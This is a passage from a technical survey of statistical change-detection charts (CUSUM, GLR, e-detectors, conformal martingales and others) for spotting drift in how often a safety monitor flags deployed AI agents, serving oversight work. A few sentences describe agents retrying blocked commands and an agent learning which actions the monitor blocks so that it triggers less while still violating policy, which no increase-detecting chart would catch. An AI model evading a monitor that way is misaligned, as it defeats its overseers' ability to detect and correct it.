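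As protection, they suggest adding a Shewhart limit at 4 to 4.5 standard deviations, so that a very high count raises an alarm whatever the average is. In the example, the limit is a count of about 79 to 82. A single broken tool could also set off this alarm. For data with such outliers, they tested the opposite rule, which ignores a single extreme observation and raises an alarm only if the next one is also extreme. They advise against using this rule routinely, because outliers are a sign of trouble.

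When the number of tasks varies from day to day, the company can average the trigger rate instead of the count, but the limit must widen on days with few tasks. Ryan and Woodall (2010), in *Control Charts for Poisson Count Data with Varying Sample Sizes*, simulated several EWMA and CUSUM charts for this case. When volume varied at random, a CUSUM based on likelihood ratios was best at detecting the rise it was designed for.

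### Estimating the size of the change

EWMA and CUSUM charts both have a setting that favours changes of a certain size. A generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) chart estimates the size from the data. For each possible starting day, let *A* be the number of triggers since then and *B* the number expected at the baseline. If the rate has risen to *m* times the baseline, the log-likelihood ratio is

*A* × ln(*m*) − *B* × (*m* − 1)

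The value of *m* that makes this largest is *A* ÷ *B*, the observed rise. Substituting it gives

*G* = the largest value, over all starting days with *A* > *B*, of *A* × ln(*A*/*B*) − (*A* − *B*)

and the chart raises an alarm when *G* passes a threshold. *Poisson-FOCuS* (2022), a method for finding gamma-ray bursts in counts of photons, uses the same curves.

In the nine-day example, the best starting day is day 5. The five counts from that day on total 300, compared with 250 expected, so the estimated new rate is 60 triggers a day and *G* is 4.70. An investigator therefore gets an estimate of when the change began and how large it is, along with the alarm.

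But the chart has not raised an alarm yet. It needs a higher threshold than the CUSUM because it searches over sizes as well as dates, which gives chance more ways to produce a high value. *Using the Generalized Likelihood Ratio Statistic for Sequential Detection of a Change-Point* (Siegmund and Venkatraman, 1995) derives approximate run lengths for normal data. Approximations of this kind put the threshold at about 5.0 nats in the example, compared with 4.2 for the CUSUM tuned to 20%. The average delay is about 5.2 days for a 20% rise and 17 days for a 10% rise. A CUSUM tuned to the actual size of the rise is faster by a few hours at 20% and by three days at 10%.

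A GLR chart can take longer to detect a change than a CUSUM given the rates before and after it. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, simulated observations in which the share of 1s rose from 50% to 60% at the change, with an ARL0 of 500. The CUSUM given both rates had a worst average delay of 91 observations. The GLR chart had a worst average delay of 124, the longest of the four methods they compared.

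Computing *G* also takes more work as data accumulate, because every observation adds a possible starting point. This hardly matters for daily counts, which have only 365 starting points in a year, but a chart that updates after each task would have 3.65 million. Some charts search only a recent window, as in *GLR Control Charts for Monitoring a Proportion* (2011), but the best window length depends on the unknown size of the change. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) avoids this choice with an algorithm equivalent to running every window length, or every size of change, at once. Each starting point defines a curve over the possible sizes of change, and the algorithm discards any curve that can no longer be the highest anywhere. *A Log-Linear Non-Parametric Online Changepoint Detection Algorithm based on Functional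 Pruning* (2023) applies the idea to yes-or-no data, such as the results of single tasks, when the baseline is known. The software described in *focus and focus-cpt* (2026) can estimate the rate both before and after the change.

The same approach works for ramps. *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, replaces the step with a straight-line drift and estimates its start and slope. This suits gradual behavioural drift better than any chart for steps, although an agent's behaviour may not drift in a straight line.

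### Adding up the evidence from every starting day

The CUSUM keeps the evidence from the most favourable starting day. The Shiryaev–Roberts chart adds up the evidence from all of them. Let *Λ* be the likelihood ratio for one day's count, which is 1.2^*x* × e^(−10) for a rise from 50 to 60. The update is

*R* (today) = (1 + *R* (yesterday)) × *Λ*

starting from zero. The 1 stands for the possibility that the change began today. Written in the same form, the CUSUM multiplies *Λ* by the larger of 1 and yesterday's value.

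On the nine counts, *R* is 1.0 on day 4, 12 on day 6, 100 on day 7 and 270 on day 9. A threshold of about 160 gives an ARL0 of a year, so this chart raises its alarm on day 9, the same day as the CUSUM. It also needs the same inputs as the CUSUM.

Bayesian methods instead estimate the probability that a change has happened, which requires a prior assumption about how often changes occur. If the rates are known to be 50 and 60 and a change has a 1 in 180 chance of starting on any day, the odds that it has already happened are close to *R* ÷ 180. On day 9 the probability is about 60%. If the daily chance is 1 in 1,000, the same nine counts give about 21%. Engineers who expect changes at different rates can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same data justify an investigation.

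Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, remove the need to know the rates. Their algorithm tracks the run length, meaning the number of observations since the last change, and keeps a probability for every possible value. Each new count leads to four steps:

1. For each possible run length, the algorithm calculates how probable the new count is, given only the data from that run.
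2. It multiplies the old probability of that run length by this figure and by the chance that no change occurs, which gives the probability that the run continues.
3. It multiplies the same quantities by the chance of a change instead, and adds the results for all run lengths. This is the probability that a new run begins.
4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

For Poisson counts, step 1 needs only the total and the number of observations in each run, plus a prior for the rate. Adams and MacKay tried this on weekly counts of British coal-mine disasters between 1851 and 1962, assuming one change per 1,000 weeks on average. They marked the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887 on the resulting graph of run lengths. The computation per observation grows with the length of the record, but dropping very improbable run lengths keeps it manageable.

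The output is easy to interpret but comes with no ARL0. A company that wants one false alarm a year has to find the right probability threshold by simulation. The algorithm also assumes that the rate is constant within a run and jumps to an unrelated value at each change. A slow ramp breaks that assumption at every step. The run length counts from the latest change, so a rise is eventually followed by a long, stable run. An alarm based on a recent change could then stop while the agents are still misbehaving at the higher rate.

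### Betting against an unchanged rate

All of these charts need a probability model to set their thresholds. An e-detector needs only a limit on the average before the change. Shin and colleagues explain it as a gambling game. An imaginary gambler receives one new dollar every day and uses all the money so far to bet that the trigger rate has risen. The update is

*M* (today) = (1 + *M* (yesterday)) × (1 + bet × return)

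where *M* is the gambler's wealth and the bet is the fraction of it at stake. The gambler may choose the bet from past data, but must do so before seeing the new data. The one condition on the game is that, if nothing has changed, the average return is zero or less, whatever happened on earlier days.

For single tasks, the return can be 199 when a task triggers the monitor and −1 when it doesn't, which averages zero at a trigger rate of 0.5%. Suppose the gambler stakes 0.1005% of the wealth on each task and receives the new dollar each morning. A trigger then multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and a task without one multiplies it by 0.998995. These are the likelihood ratios for a rise from 0.5% to 0.6%, so the game reproduces the Shiryaev–Roberts chart. Other bets correspond to other suspected rises.

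The guarantee holds because betting cannot increase the average wealth while nothing has changed, so the average can grow only through the extra dollar a day. For any stopping rule that uses only data already seen, the average wealth when the gambler stops is therefore at most the average number of days played. If the gambler stops when the wealth reaches 365 dollars, the average wealth at that moment is at least 365 dollars, so the average number of days is at least 365. In general, an alarm at 1/*α* has an ARL0 of at least 1/*α*.

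This argument does not require Poisson counts or independent tasks. Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose form, injuries and opponents could not be modelled exactly. They assumed that the team's chance of winning, given its past results, was at most 49% before any improvement, and they required an ARL0 of at least 1,000 games. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

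### What the guarantee costs

The threshold of 365 is safe but usually higher than necessary, because the wealth tends to jump past it. If the counts are Poisson, the Shiryaev–Roberts chart with this threshold has an ARL0 of more than two years. Raising the threshold from 160 to 365 increases the delay in detecting a 20% rise by just under a day, from about five days to about six. In Shin and colleagues' simulation, their version with the guaranteed threshold had a shorter worst average delay than the GLR chart. When the change came late, their version was even faster than the CUSUM that was given both rates.

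The same threshold is much more conservative for an e-detector that uses only the starting day with the strongest evidence, as a CUSUM does. On the Cavaliers' points differences, the summing version raised its alarm in March 2015 and the CUSUM version in February 2016. Shin and colleagues recommend the summing version when using a guaranteed threshold.

The detection delay grows quickly when the company assumes less. The six-day delay assumes that, until the change, each task's chance of a trigger is at most 0.5% given everything that came before. If a broken tool raises that chance for an afternoon, the assumption fails. A weaker assumption is that the expected number of triggers each day is at most 50, however they cluster within the day. The return for a day is then count ÷ 50 − 1, and the gambler can stake at most the whole wealth, because a day without triggers loses the entire stake.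 A day with 60 triggers now multiplies the wealth by at most 1.2, instead of about 2.6. Starting from zero, the detector needs about 24 days to find a 20% rise.

If the company doesn't know how large the rise will be, it can run several bets side by side and average their wealth, since the average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector. With three equally weighted bets, the average is never below a third of the best one's wealth. Making up that factor takes at most 1.1 nats of evidence, which delays detection of a 20% rise by at most 1.2 days.

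A wrong baseline is more serious. If the true mean is 51.3 instead of 50, the gambler's expected wealth grows by 30% a day before adding new dollars. The proof then fails, even though the agents have not changed. A cautious company could set the baseline two standard errors higher, at 52.6. The evidence from a real rise to 60 would then drop from 0.94 nats a day to 0.50, which nearly doubles the delay.

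Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, estimate the baseline from a separate set of earlier data. They prove that the ARL0 guarantee holds in the limit as that set grows. The gambler must choose what to bet on without looking at this set. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) addresses the more general problem where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown.

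### Using ranks instead of a baseline

A conformal test martingale needs no baseline, because it ranks each new count among all the counts so far. The *p*-value is the share of counts below the new one, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely, these *p*-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The martingale is the wealth of a gambler who bets that too many of them will be high. No bet makes money on average while nothing has changed, so the ARL0 guarantee follows as before. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposes using this wealth to decide when a prediction model needs retraining. In one of its tests, the wealth began to climb soon after the data changed and reached about 10^70.

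Until recently the method could be very slow. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, constructed cases in which the delay of the standard versions grows at least with the square root of the ARL0, so demanding ten times fewer false alarms makes the delay about three times longer. Their new version restarts a mixture of bets at every possible starting day and learns how to score the data before ranking them. Its delay approaches ln(ARL0) ÷ *D*, the best that a CUSUM with full knowledge of both distributions can achieve. This result holds in the limit of late changes and large ARL0, and a company with thirty days of records is far from that limit.

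The ranks also adapt to a change, because every count after the rise joins the comparison set. If the rate rises after 30 days, half the set comes from the new rate by day 60, and a count of 60 no longer ranks especially high. When the rate rises slowly, the ranks have even more time to adjust. Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for deployed agents. If weekends are quieter than weekdays, the order of the counts matters even before any change. Xie doubts that the assumption holds for language models in use, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools create feedback loops.

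Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also point out a weakness of the ARL0. A chart that is likely to raise a false alarm early can still have a long average run if its other runs are long enough. Their detectors limit this early risk as well. With the ARL0 set to 365 days, the chance of a false alarm within the first 30 days is at most 30/365, or about 8%. A company could instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to, say, 5%, but the detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so drift takes longer to detect in an agent that has behaved well for years.

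### Comparison of the methods

The last column covers the false-alarm guarantee, except for the Bayesian method, which has none.

| Method | Needed in advance | Changes found fastest | What invalidates the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | Baseline and distribution of counts | Large jumps | Wrong baseline, or more variation than assumed |
| CUSUM | Baseline, distribution and size of rise | Lasting steps of about the chosen size | Wrong baseline, extra variation, or dependence between days |
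| EWMA | Baseline, distribution and weight | Lasting steps of the size that suits the weight | The same as for CUSUM |
| GLR | Type of distribution, and usually the baseline | Steps of unknown size; ramps in the drift version | The same as for CUSUM |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | Baseline, distribution and size of rise | Steps of about the chosen size, especially late ones | The same as for CUSUM |
| Bayesian online detection | Type of distribution, and priors for the rates and the frequency of changes | Abrupt jumps that fit the priors | No ARL0 guarantee; unsuitable priors or ramps make its probabilities unreliable |
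| E-detector | Upper limit on the average before the change, and a bet | Steps that suit the bet | An average above that limit before any change |
| Conformal martingale | A way to rank observations, and a bet | Abrupt changes after a long stable record | Weekly cycles, trends or dependence before any change |

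## Simulations of slow, rare and clustered triggers

The delays in the earlier tables assume that behaviour changes in a single step, that triggers are plentiful and arrive independently, and that the company knows the baseline exactly. Real agents probably violate all three assumptions. Statisticians in industrial quality control have studied the same problems, mostly by running control charts on simulated data or by computing run lengths numerically.

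### Slow ramps

Suppose that the mean count starts at 50 and rises by 0.25 triggers a day, every day. On day *t* of this ramp the mean is 50 + 0.25*t*. The earlier approximation for *D*, the average evidence in one day's count, gives

evidence on day *t* ≈ (0.25*t*)² ÷ (2 × 50) = 0.000625*t*² nats

The daily evidence is 0.06 nats on day 10 and 0.56 on day 30. It grows with the square of the day number, so the first 30 days supply a total of 5.9 nats, which is the natural logarithm of 365. By day 30 the mean has risen 15% to 57.5. The last ten days supply 70% of the evidence and the first ten supply 4%.

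Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, extended Lorden's limit for large ARL0 to rates that keep changing. The best worst-case delay is then about the time that the expected evidence takes to reach ln(ARL0). Replacing the sum by an integral gives a formula for other ramps:

delay ≈ (6 × baseline × ln(ARL0) ÷ slope²)^(1/3)

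Halving the slope lengthens the detection delay from 30 days to 48, but the rate has risen only 12% by then. Because of the cube root, reducing false alarms from one a year to one a decade adds less than four days to the delay.

To reach this limit, a company would need a chart designed for ramps, and Page's simple recursion doesn't work for them. After a step, the chart can safely discard the days before the last zero, but on a ramp, a very high count today fits best with a drift that began long ago, so the most likely starting date can move backwards. Liang and colleagues therefore recompute the evidence for every starting date in a recent window. They also show that fading drift is much harder to detect. If the daily evidence shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, the total grows only with the logarithm of time, and their result no longer holds.

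Ordinary charts do surprisingly well on ramps. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* reproduces run lengths that Zou, Liu and Wang published in 2009 and provides software to check them. The software computes the ordinary run length from a point where the drift is assumed to stop, then works backwards one observation at a time. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* gives the corresponding EWMA figures. All the charts below have an ARL0 of about 1,730 observations. The published figures are for normally distributed data, and the first column converts their slopes to the example's standard deviation of 7.07.

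| Triggers added to the mean each day | CUSUM tuned to 7% | CUSUM tuned to 21% | EWMA, *a* = 0.035 | EWMA, *a* = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 231 | 317 | 215 | 297 |
| 0.07 | 56.9 | 69.3 | 55.6 | 66.1 |
| 0.35 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| 0.71 | 15.4 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 13.8 |
| 7.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

The entries are average delays in days. For a ramp of 0.35 triggers a day, the four charts' delays differ by at most a day. A ramp passes through every size of rise, so tuning a chart to the wrong size adds less delay than it would for a step. Tuning matters more when drift is very slow. In the top row, the mean has risen by less than two triggers when the fastest chart raises its alarm. By then, one in eight charts would have raised a false alarm if there had been no drift.

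For the ramp of 0.25 a day, interpolating in the table gives a CUSUM delay of 27 to 29 days, and extrapolating to an ARL0 of 365 gives roughly 23. That is less than the 30-day benchmark because the benchmark, like the earlier figure of 6.3 days for a step, is only the leading term for large ARL0. The single-day chart takes about 35 days, which is about 12 days longer than the CUSUM, compared with 36 days longer for a sudden 10% rise.

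An ordinary CUSUM also gives a poor estimate of when a ramp began. If *k* is 52.5, the sum tends to fall until the mean passes that value on day 10, so an investigator who starts from the sum's last zero will probably miss the beginning of the ramp. *A Generalized Likelihood Ratio Control Chart for Monitoring the Process Mean* (Xu, Wang and Reynolds, 2013) compared a GLR chart designed for straight-line drift with one designed for steps. On true straight-line drifts, the drift chart detected the change sooner and dated it more accurately over a wide range of slopes.

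A change may also start large and then shrink, for example if developers repair part of a fault. In *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, Han and Tsung (2005) simulated a shift that began at one standard deviation and settled at a quarter of that, with an ARL0 of about 870. A CUSUM tuned to the original size took 128 observations on average to detect the shift, and a GLR chart took 126. A cumulative score chart, which is a CUSUM whose expected shift follows a chosen pattern, took 69 when its pattern also shrank to a quarter. Han and Tsung had proved that, with a few exceptions, the GLR chart is best as the ARL0 goes to infinity, and they concluded that 870 was too small for the proof to apply.

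### Rare triggers

If a company keeps a separate chart for each agent and type of trigger, some charts may average only one trigger every four days. On such a chart, 78% of days have no triggers. *Properties of the exponential EWMA chart with parameter estimation* explains that charts of counts can become ineffective for rare defects because the plotted value is zero almost all the time.

A single-day chart that raises an alarm at three triggers in a day has an ARL0 of 463 days. If the rate doubles to one trigger every two days, the average delay before an alarm is 70 days. A CUSUM that adds 1 for each trigger, subtracts 0.36 for each day and raises an alarm at 5 has the same ARL0, but it detects the doubling after 28 days, or about 14 triggers. No chart can do much better, because a handful of triggers provides little evidence that the rate has changed.

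In 1999, Reynolds and Stoumbos showed that a Bernoulli CUSUM, updated after every item, detects changes substantially faster than a Shewhart chart of grouped items. It is also better than a CUSUM of the grouped counts. They proved that the Bernoulli CUSUM is equivalent to a chart of the number of good items between bad ones, so the company can use whichever is easier to program.

In *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, Mousavi and Reynolds compared a Shewhart chart, which checks items in groups of 100, with a Bernoulli CUSUM. In the process they studied, 1% of items are defective and neighbouring items are slightly correlated. Both charts gave a false alarm about every 17,000 items. When the defect rate doubled, the Shewhart chart took 1,679 items on average to detect the change, and the CUSUM took 848. When half of all items became defective, the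 Shewhart chart still took 57 items, because it had to wait for the end of a group. Raising the alarm as soon as a group reached its limit cut the delay to 9.5 items. Likewise, a company with a single-day limit of 72 triggers has no reason to wait until midnight once the count reaches 72.

The effect of grouping depends on how long each group's period is compared with the detection delay. Schuh, Woodall and Camelio compared CUSUMs of grouped counts with CUSUMs of the times between events, and found that the loss from grouping can be significant. For the trigger that occurs every four days, updating the CUSUM once a day instead of continuously adds only about half a day to a 28-day delay. Updating it once a month would add about two weeks.

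The sets method, also common in health surveillance, raises an alarm after several short gaps in a row. Sego, Woodall and Reynolds (2008), in *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates*, found that the Bernoulli CUSUM was faster in all but a very few of the many cases they tried. A long gap resets the sets method completely but only lowers a CUSUM.

*Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (2019) points out that a chart combining several rare types takes longer to detect a change if it updates only after every type has occurred. If ten types each occur on average once every four days, the average wait for all ten to appear is nearly 12 days.

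### Clustered triggers

One faulty session can produce many triggers. After the monitor blocks a command, an agent may try a slightly different one, which the monitor also flags. An agent caught in a loop may repeat the same mistake until someone stops it. In each case the triggers share one cause, but a chart of the total counts each of them as separate evidence.

It takes few such sessions to disturb a chart. Suppose that 96% of the sessions with any triggers have one, and the other 4% have six. The average is 1.2 triggers per session, and the average of the squares is 2.4. If the sessions themselves occur independently, then

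variance of the daily count = mean × (average of squares ÷ average) = 50 × 2 = 100

which is twice the Poisson variance. Statisticians call such data overdispersed.

Doubling the variance reduces the ARL0 of the CUSUM tuned to a 10% rise from 365 days to about 66 (by Siegmund's approximation), and the ARL0 of the one tuned to 20% to about 45. The company would get a false alarm roughly every two months instead of every year, although neither the agents' behaviour nor the average count has changed.

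*Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) applies charts designed for a Poisson mean of 1.48 to counts of particles from a manufacturing process. A chart of single counts raised an alarm at the 13th count, and an EWMA chart raised one at the 31st. The data were overdispersed, so the alarms were due to the Poisson model being wrong, but they could have been mistaken for signs of a fault in the manufacturing process.

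The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold. The CUSUM tuned to a 10% rise needs a threshold of 67 triggers instead of 37 to restore an ARL0 of 365 days. Its average delay in detecting such a rise then grows from 14 days to 24. The delay grows proportionally less for ramps, where doubling the variance multiplies the ideal delay by the cube root of 2, from 30 days to about 38.

Counting sessions with at least one trigger is usually better. The example has about 42 of these a day, and their count has a Poisson distribution if they are independent. A chart of sessions detects a 10% rise in 16 days, so it recovers most of the speed lost to clustering. But it cannot detect an agent that starts to retry blocked commands more persistently, because the number of affected sessions stays the same while the triggers in each one increase. If persistence matters, the company needs a second chart of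 triggers per affected session.

If only daily totals are available, the chart can use a larger variance. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (2024) describes a correction by Laney that multiplies the Poisson variance by a constant. The negative binomial distribution is the usual alternative, with

variance = mean + mean² ÷ *n*

where a smaller *n* means more clustering. For a mean of 50 and a variance of 100, *n* is 50. The two corrections agree at this volume but not at others. If the number of tasks doubles, the mean goes to 100, and the variance becomes 200 under Laney's correction and 300 under the negative binomial with the same *n*. Retries within sessions fit Laney's correction, because twice as many sessions simply produce twice as many independent clusters. A tool that breaks for every user at once fits the negative binomial better, because it raises the rate for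 the whole day's work.

*The Negative Binomial Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Chart with Estimated Control Limits* reports that a negative binomial EWMA chart is more effective than a chart of single counts for monitoring defects on semiconductor wafers. It also warns that estimating the distribution accurately may take a very large sample, which factories seldom have. A company with thirty days of trigger counts will have the same difficulty, because a few bad days largely determine the estimate of *n*.

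### When one trigger makes the next more likely

Clustering also affects charts that update after each task or action. Mousavi and Reynolds modelled it with a Markov chain in which the chance of a defect depends only on whether the previous item was defective. If *p* is the long-run defect rate and *ρ* the correlation between neighbouring items, then

chance of a defect after a defect = *p* + *ρ* × (1 − *p*)

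With *p* at 1% and *ρ* at 0.2, this chance is 20.8%. They designed a Bernoulli CUSUM for independent items, tuned it to detect a rise from 1% to 2.5%, and computed how often it would give false alarms on correlated items.

| Correlation | Chance of a defect after a defect | Items between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 29,249 |
| 0.05 | 6% | 18,465 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 12,661 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 6,988 |
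| 0.5 | 51% | 2,271 |

A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice in a log, but it cuts the ARL0 by more than a third. The Shewhart chart of groups of 100 did no better, and its ARL0 fell from 29,135 items to 6,000 at a correlation of 0.2.

Their remedy is a CUSUM that uses the likelihood ratio for the Markov chain. At a correlation of 0.2, a defect after a good item adds 0.92 to the sum, but a defect right after another defect adds only 0.06. Repeats count for very little because they would be common even at the normal rate. With thresholds set for equal false alarms, this chart needed 897 items on average to detect a doubling of the defect rate, compared with 1,115 for the ordinary Bernoulli CUSUM. It was slower only for very large jumps, where runs of defects were strong evidence of a change.

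To use this chart for agents, a company has to put the actions in the right order. Thousands of sessions run at once, so consecutive entries in a combined log usually come from different users, and a retry may be hundreds of lines below the first attempt. The model fits the sequence of actions within one session much better, but even then it uses only the previous action, so it misses an agent that makes a harmless call between two attempts at the same blocked command.

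Counts can also be correlated from one day to the next, for example when a broken tool takes several days to repair. If the correlation between consecutive days is one third and fades geometrically over longer gaps, a long sum of counts has twice the variance it would have if the days were independent. This affects a CUSUM roughly as badly as doubling the daily variance would. Comparing the mean and variance of daily counts would not reveal the correlation, because each day's count can still follow a Poisson distribution. *Stein EWMA Control Charts for Count Processes* (2024) develops EWMA charts for autocorrelated counts with either Poisson or negative binomial distributions.

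### Baselines from too few days

Most of these studies assume that the baseline is known exactly, although in practice it is estimated from limited past data. *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties* (Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues, 2006) reviews research on the effects of this estimation. *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated* (Jones, Champ and Rigdon) shows that an EWMA chart with estimated parameters can give substantially more false alarms and also be less sensitive to real changes.

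These two faults mostly affect different charts, although they seem to contradict each other. The following results show how an error of 1.3 triggers in either direction (one standard error for a thirty-day baseline) affects the CUSUM tuned to a 10% rise.

| True mean when the chart assumes 50 | ARL0 | Delay for a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 48.7 | about 1,800 days | 24 days |
| 50 | 365 days | 14 days |
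| 51.3 | about 100 days | 10 days |

About one company in six will have a baseline at least this much too low and get a false alarm at least once every 100 days or so. Another one in six will have a baseline at least this much too high and take more than three weeks to detect a 10% rise.

Charts that are good at detecting small rises are the most vulnerable to a baseline set too low. The same error reduces the single-day chart's ARL0 from 365 days only to about 200, because that chart uses one day's count at a time. A CUSUM adds up the error day after day, so it can't distinguish an extra 1.3 triggers a day caused by slightly worse agents from the same excess caused by a baseline that was slightly too low from the start.

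An average over many possible baselines can hide how far a chart built from any one of them misses its target. *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* (2025) simulated charts with a target ARL0 of about 370. With 30 baseline observations, the average ARL0 was 340, but the listed values ranged from 105 to 513. With 100 observations they ranged from 201 to 496, and with 1,000 from about 315 to 422. Each observation is one event, so collecting 1,000 takes 20 days for a trigger that occurs 50 times a day and about 11 years for one that occurs every four days.

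Collecting more baseline data reduces the error slowly. The baseline would need about three years of unchanged records before an error of one standard error reduced the ARL0 of the CUSUM tuned to 10% by only a fifth. By then the company will have replaced the underlying model several times. The company can instead set a threshold that gives an ARL0 of 365 days even if the true mean is 51.3. This raises the threshold from 37 triggers to 59 and the delay in detecting a 10% rise from 14 days to 23. Updating the baseline as new data arrive also reduces the error, but a slow ramp can then become part of the baseline.

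Clustering makes these problems worse. If the daily variance is 100, the standard error of a thirty-day baseline is 1.8 triggers instead of 1.3. Even after the company raises the threshold to allow for clustering, an error of that size reduces the ARL0 from 365 days to about 90.

### How far simulations apply to agents

Some published comparisons are unreliable even for the factories they describe. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) examined charts that add extra rules, such as requiring two high values in a row. One study had compared its modified EWMA charts with many others but not with a standard EWMA. When the critique made that comparison, a standard EWMA with a weight of 0.1 was the fastest to detect changes of every size. The critique also repeated a comparison of modified CUSUMs, using corrected limits and 100 million simulated runs, and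 found no convincing reason to give up the standard CUSUM. In health surveillance, according to *Applications of Control Charts in Medicine and Epidemiology*, many earlier comparisons of methods for rare events reached misleading conclusions because their assumptions were unrealistic or unstated.

Even a correct simulation only shows how a chart responds to a pattern the researcher chose, and the typical pattern of drift in agents is still largely unknown. Drift might produce a straight ramp, a series of small steps, or longer runs of retries in the same number of sessions. An agent that learns which actions the monitor blocks could also produce fewer triggers while violating the policy just as often, and no chart designed to detect increases would signal. Extra triggers in a real log may also have a cause other than drift, which simulated data excludes by definition.

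A company can make the simulations more realistic by replaying its own records. It can draw whole days at random from a quiet period, which preserves the clusters within each day, then add extra triggers from a chosen date and measure how long detection takes. Drawing days individually removes any correlation between them, so the company should draw blocks of several consecutive days if it suspects that bad days come in runs.

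A trial on live data is a much weaker test. If clustering has reduced a chart's ARL0 from 365 days to 66, there is still about a 63% chance that a thirty-day trial will produce no false alarms.

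## Changes in workload and the choice between fixed and moving baselines

Simulations usually test a chart on the same kind of work every day, but a deployed agent's work depends on what its users need. As the earlier example of infrastructure work showed, a change in the mix of tasks can look like drift, and the effect is larger when trigger rates differ more between types of task. Suppose edits trigger the monitor 0.25% of the time and infrastructure work 1.5%. If infrastructure work grows from 20% to 30% of tasks, with edits making up the rest, the overall trigger rate rises from 0.5% to 0.625%.

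| | Edits | Infrastructure | Triggers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mix and behaviour | 8,000 at 0.25% = 20 | 2,000 at 1.5% = 30 | 50 |
| More infrastructure work, same behaviour | 7,000 at 0.25% = 17.5 | 3,000 at 1.5% = 45 | 62.5 |
| Less infrastructure work, 20% more triggers on both types | 8,667 at 0.3% = 26 | 1,333 at 1.8% = 24 | 50 |

The extra 12.5 triggers a day in the second row would set off the CUSUM tuned to a 20% rise after three or four days on average. The workload can also change gradually. If the share of infrastructure work grows by one percentage point every five days, the daily count rises by 0.25 triggers each day, the same ramp used as an example of drift in the simulations.

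In the third row, a change in the mix of tasks hides a real deterioration. If the share of infrastructure work had fallen to 10%, the count would have dropped to 45, although both types of task were producing more triggers. This kind of reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. The deterioration may also cause the change in the mix, because users who find an agent unreliable on infrastructure work may stop giving it any.

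Usage records show that workloads change over days, weeks and months. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) examined 6.12 billion requests to a platform that hosts language models. Over the year, daily volume rose and then fell, inputs grew longer and outputs shorter, and the number of models in use each day rose from fewer than 100 to more than 400 before declining. The mix of requests can also depend on how people reach the system. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and found that health was the leading topic on mobile devices at every hour and in every month. A company that adds a mobile app to an existing service should therefore expect its mix of requests to change.

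### Dividing by volume and separating task types

The simplest correction is to divide triggers by the amount of work, which removes the effect of growth and of quiet weekends. The company still has to choose a unit of work, and agents' tasks vary greatly in size. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers two weeks of activity on a platform for general-purpose agents, with 1.42 million tasks and 11.7 million requests to language models. The median task took two requests, but the mean was about eight. The busiest 5% of sessions made 56% of all requests, which works out at about 138 each, compared with about six for each of the other sessions.

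If each request leads to roughly one action, a monitor that checks every action does more than half of its checks in just 5% of sessions. The number of triggers per session would then jump whenever there were a few more long sessions. Measuring triggers per action avoids this problem, but it can hide drift if the agents themselves start to take more actions.

All three rows of the table have 10,000 tasks, so dividing by volume does not correct for the change in task mix. Separate charts for edits and infrastructure work avoid this problem, because each type's trigger rate does not depend on its share of the tasks. But splitting the data delays detection. If triggers rise by 20% on both types, and the two charts together give one false alarm a year, the infrastructure chart takes 8.5 days on average to raise an alarm and the edits chart takes 12, compared with 4.9 for the pooled CUSUM.

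The company can recover this speed by combining the types again. Each day, it multiplies the number of tasks of each type by that type's baseline rate and adds the results to get an expected count. The reference value *k* for a 20% rise is then 1.097 times the expected count, instead of a fixed 54.85. On a day with 7,000 edits and 3,000 infrastructure tasks, the expected count is 62.5 and *k* is 68.6, so 62 triggers would lower the sum. At the usual mix, the chart works like the ordinary CUSUM.

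### Weekly cycles and growth

Workloads also have regular cycles. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, users started 64% of tasks and automated processes started the rest. User-started tasks followed the working day, while automated ones were spread more evenly, so the mix depended on the hour and the day of the week. Suppose user-started tasks trigger the monitor 0.6% of the time and automated ones 0.32%. With 64% of tasks started by users, the overall rate is 0.5%. If users start only a third as many tasks at weekends, the overall rate falls to 0.42% every Saturday and returns to normal on Monday.

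If the company records who started each task, the expected count already allows for this cycle. Otherwise it can estimate a separate baseline for each day of the week, but four weeks of records contain only four Saturdays. If the mean is 50 triggers a day, its standard error is 3.5 when estimated from four Saturdays, compared with 1.3 for the thirty-day baseline. It is better to estimate one weekday level and one weekend level, or to collect more weeks. Older weeks may still be useful for estimating the cycle, because Nixon and colleagues found that weekly and daily cycles persisted through a year in which most other features of the workload changed.

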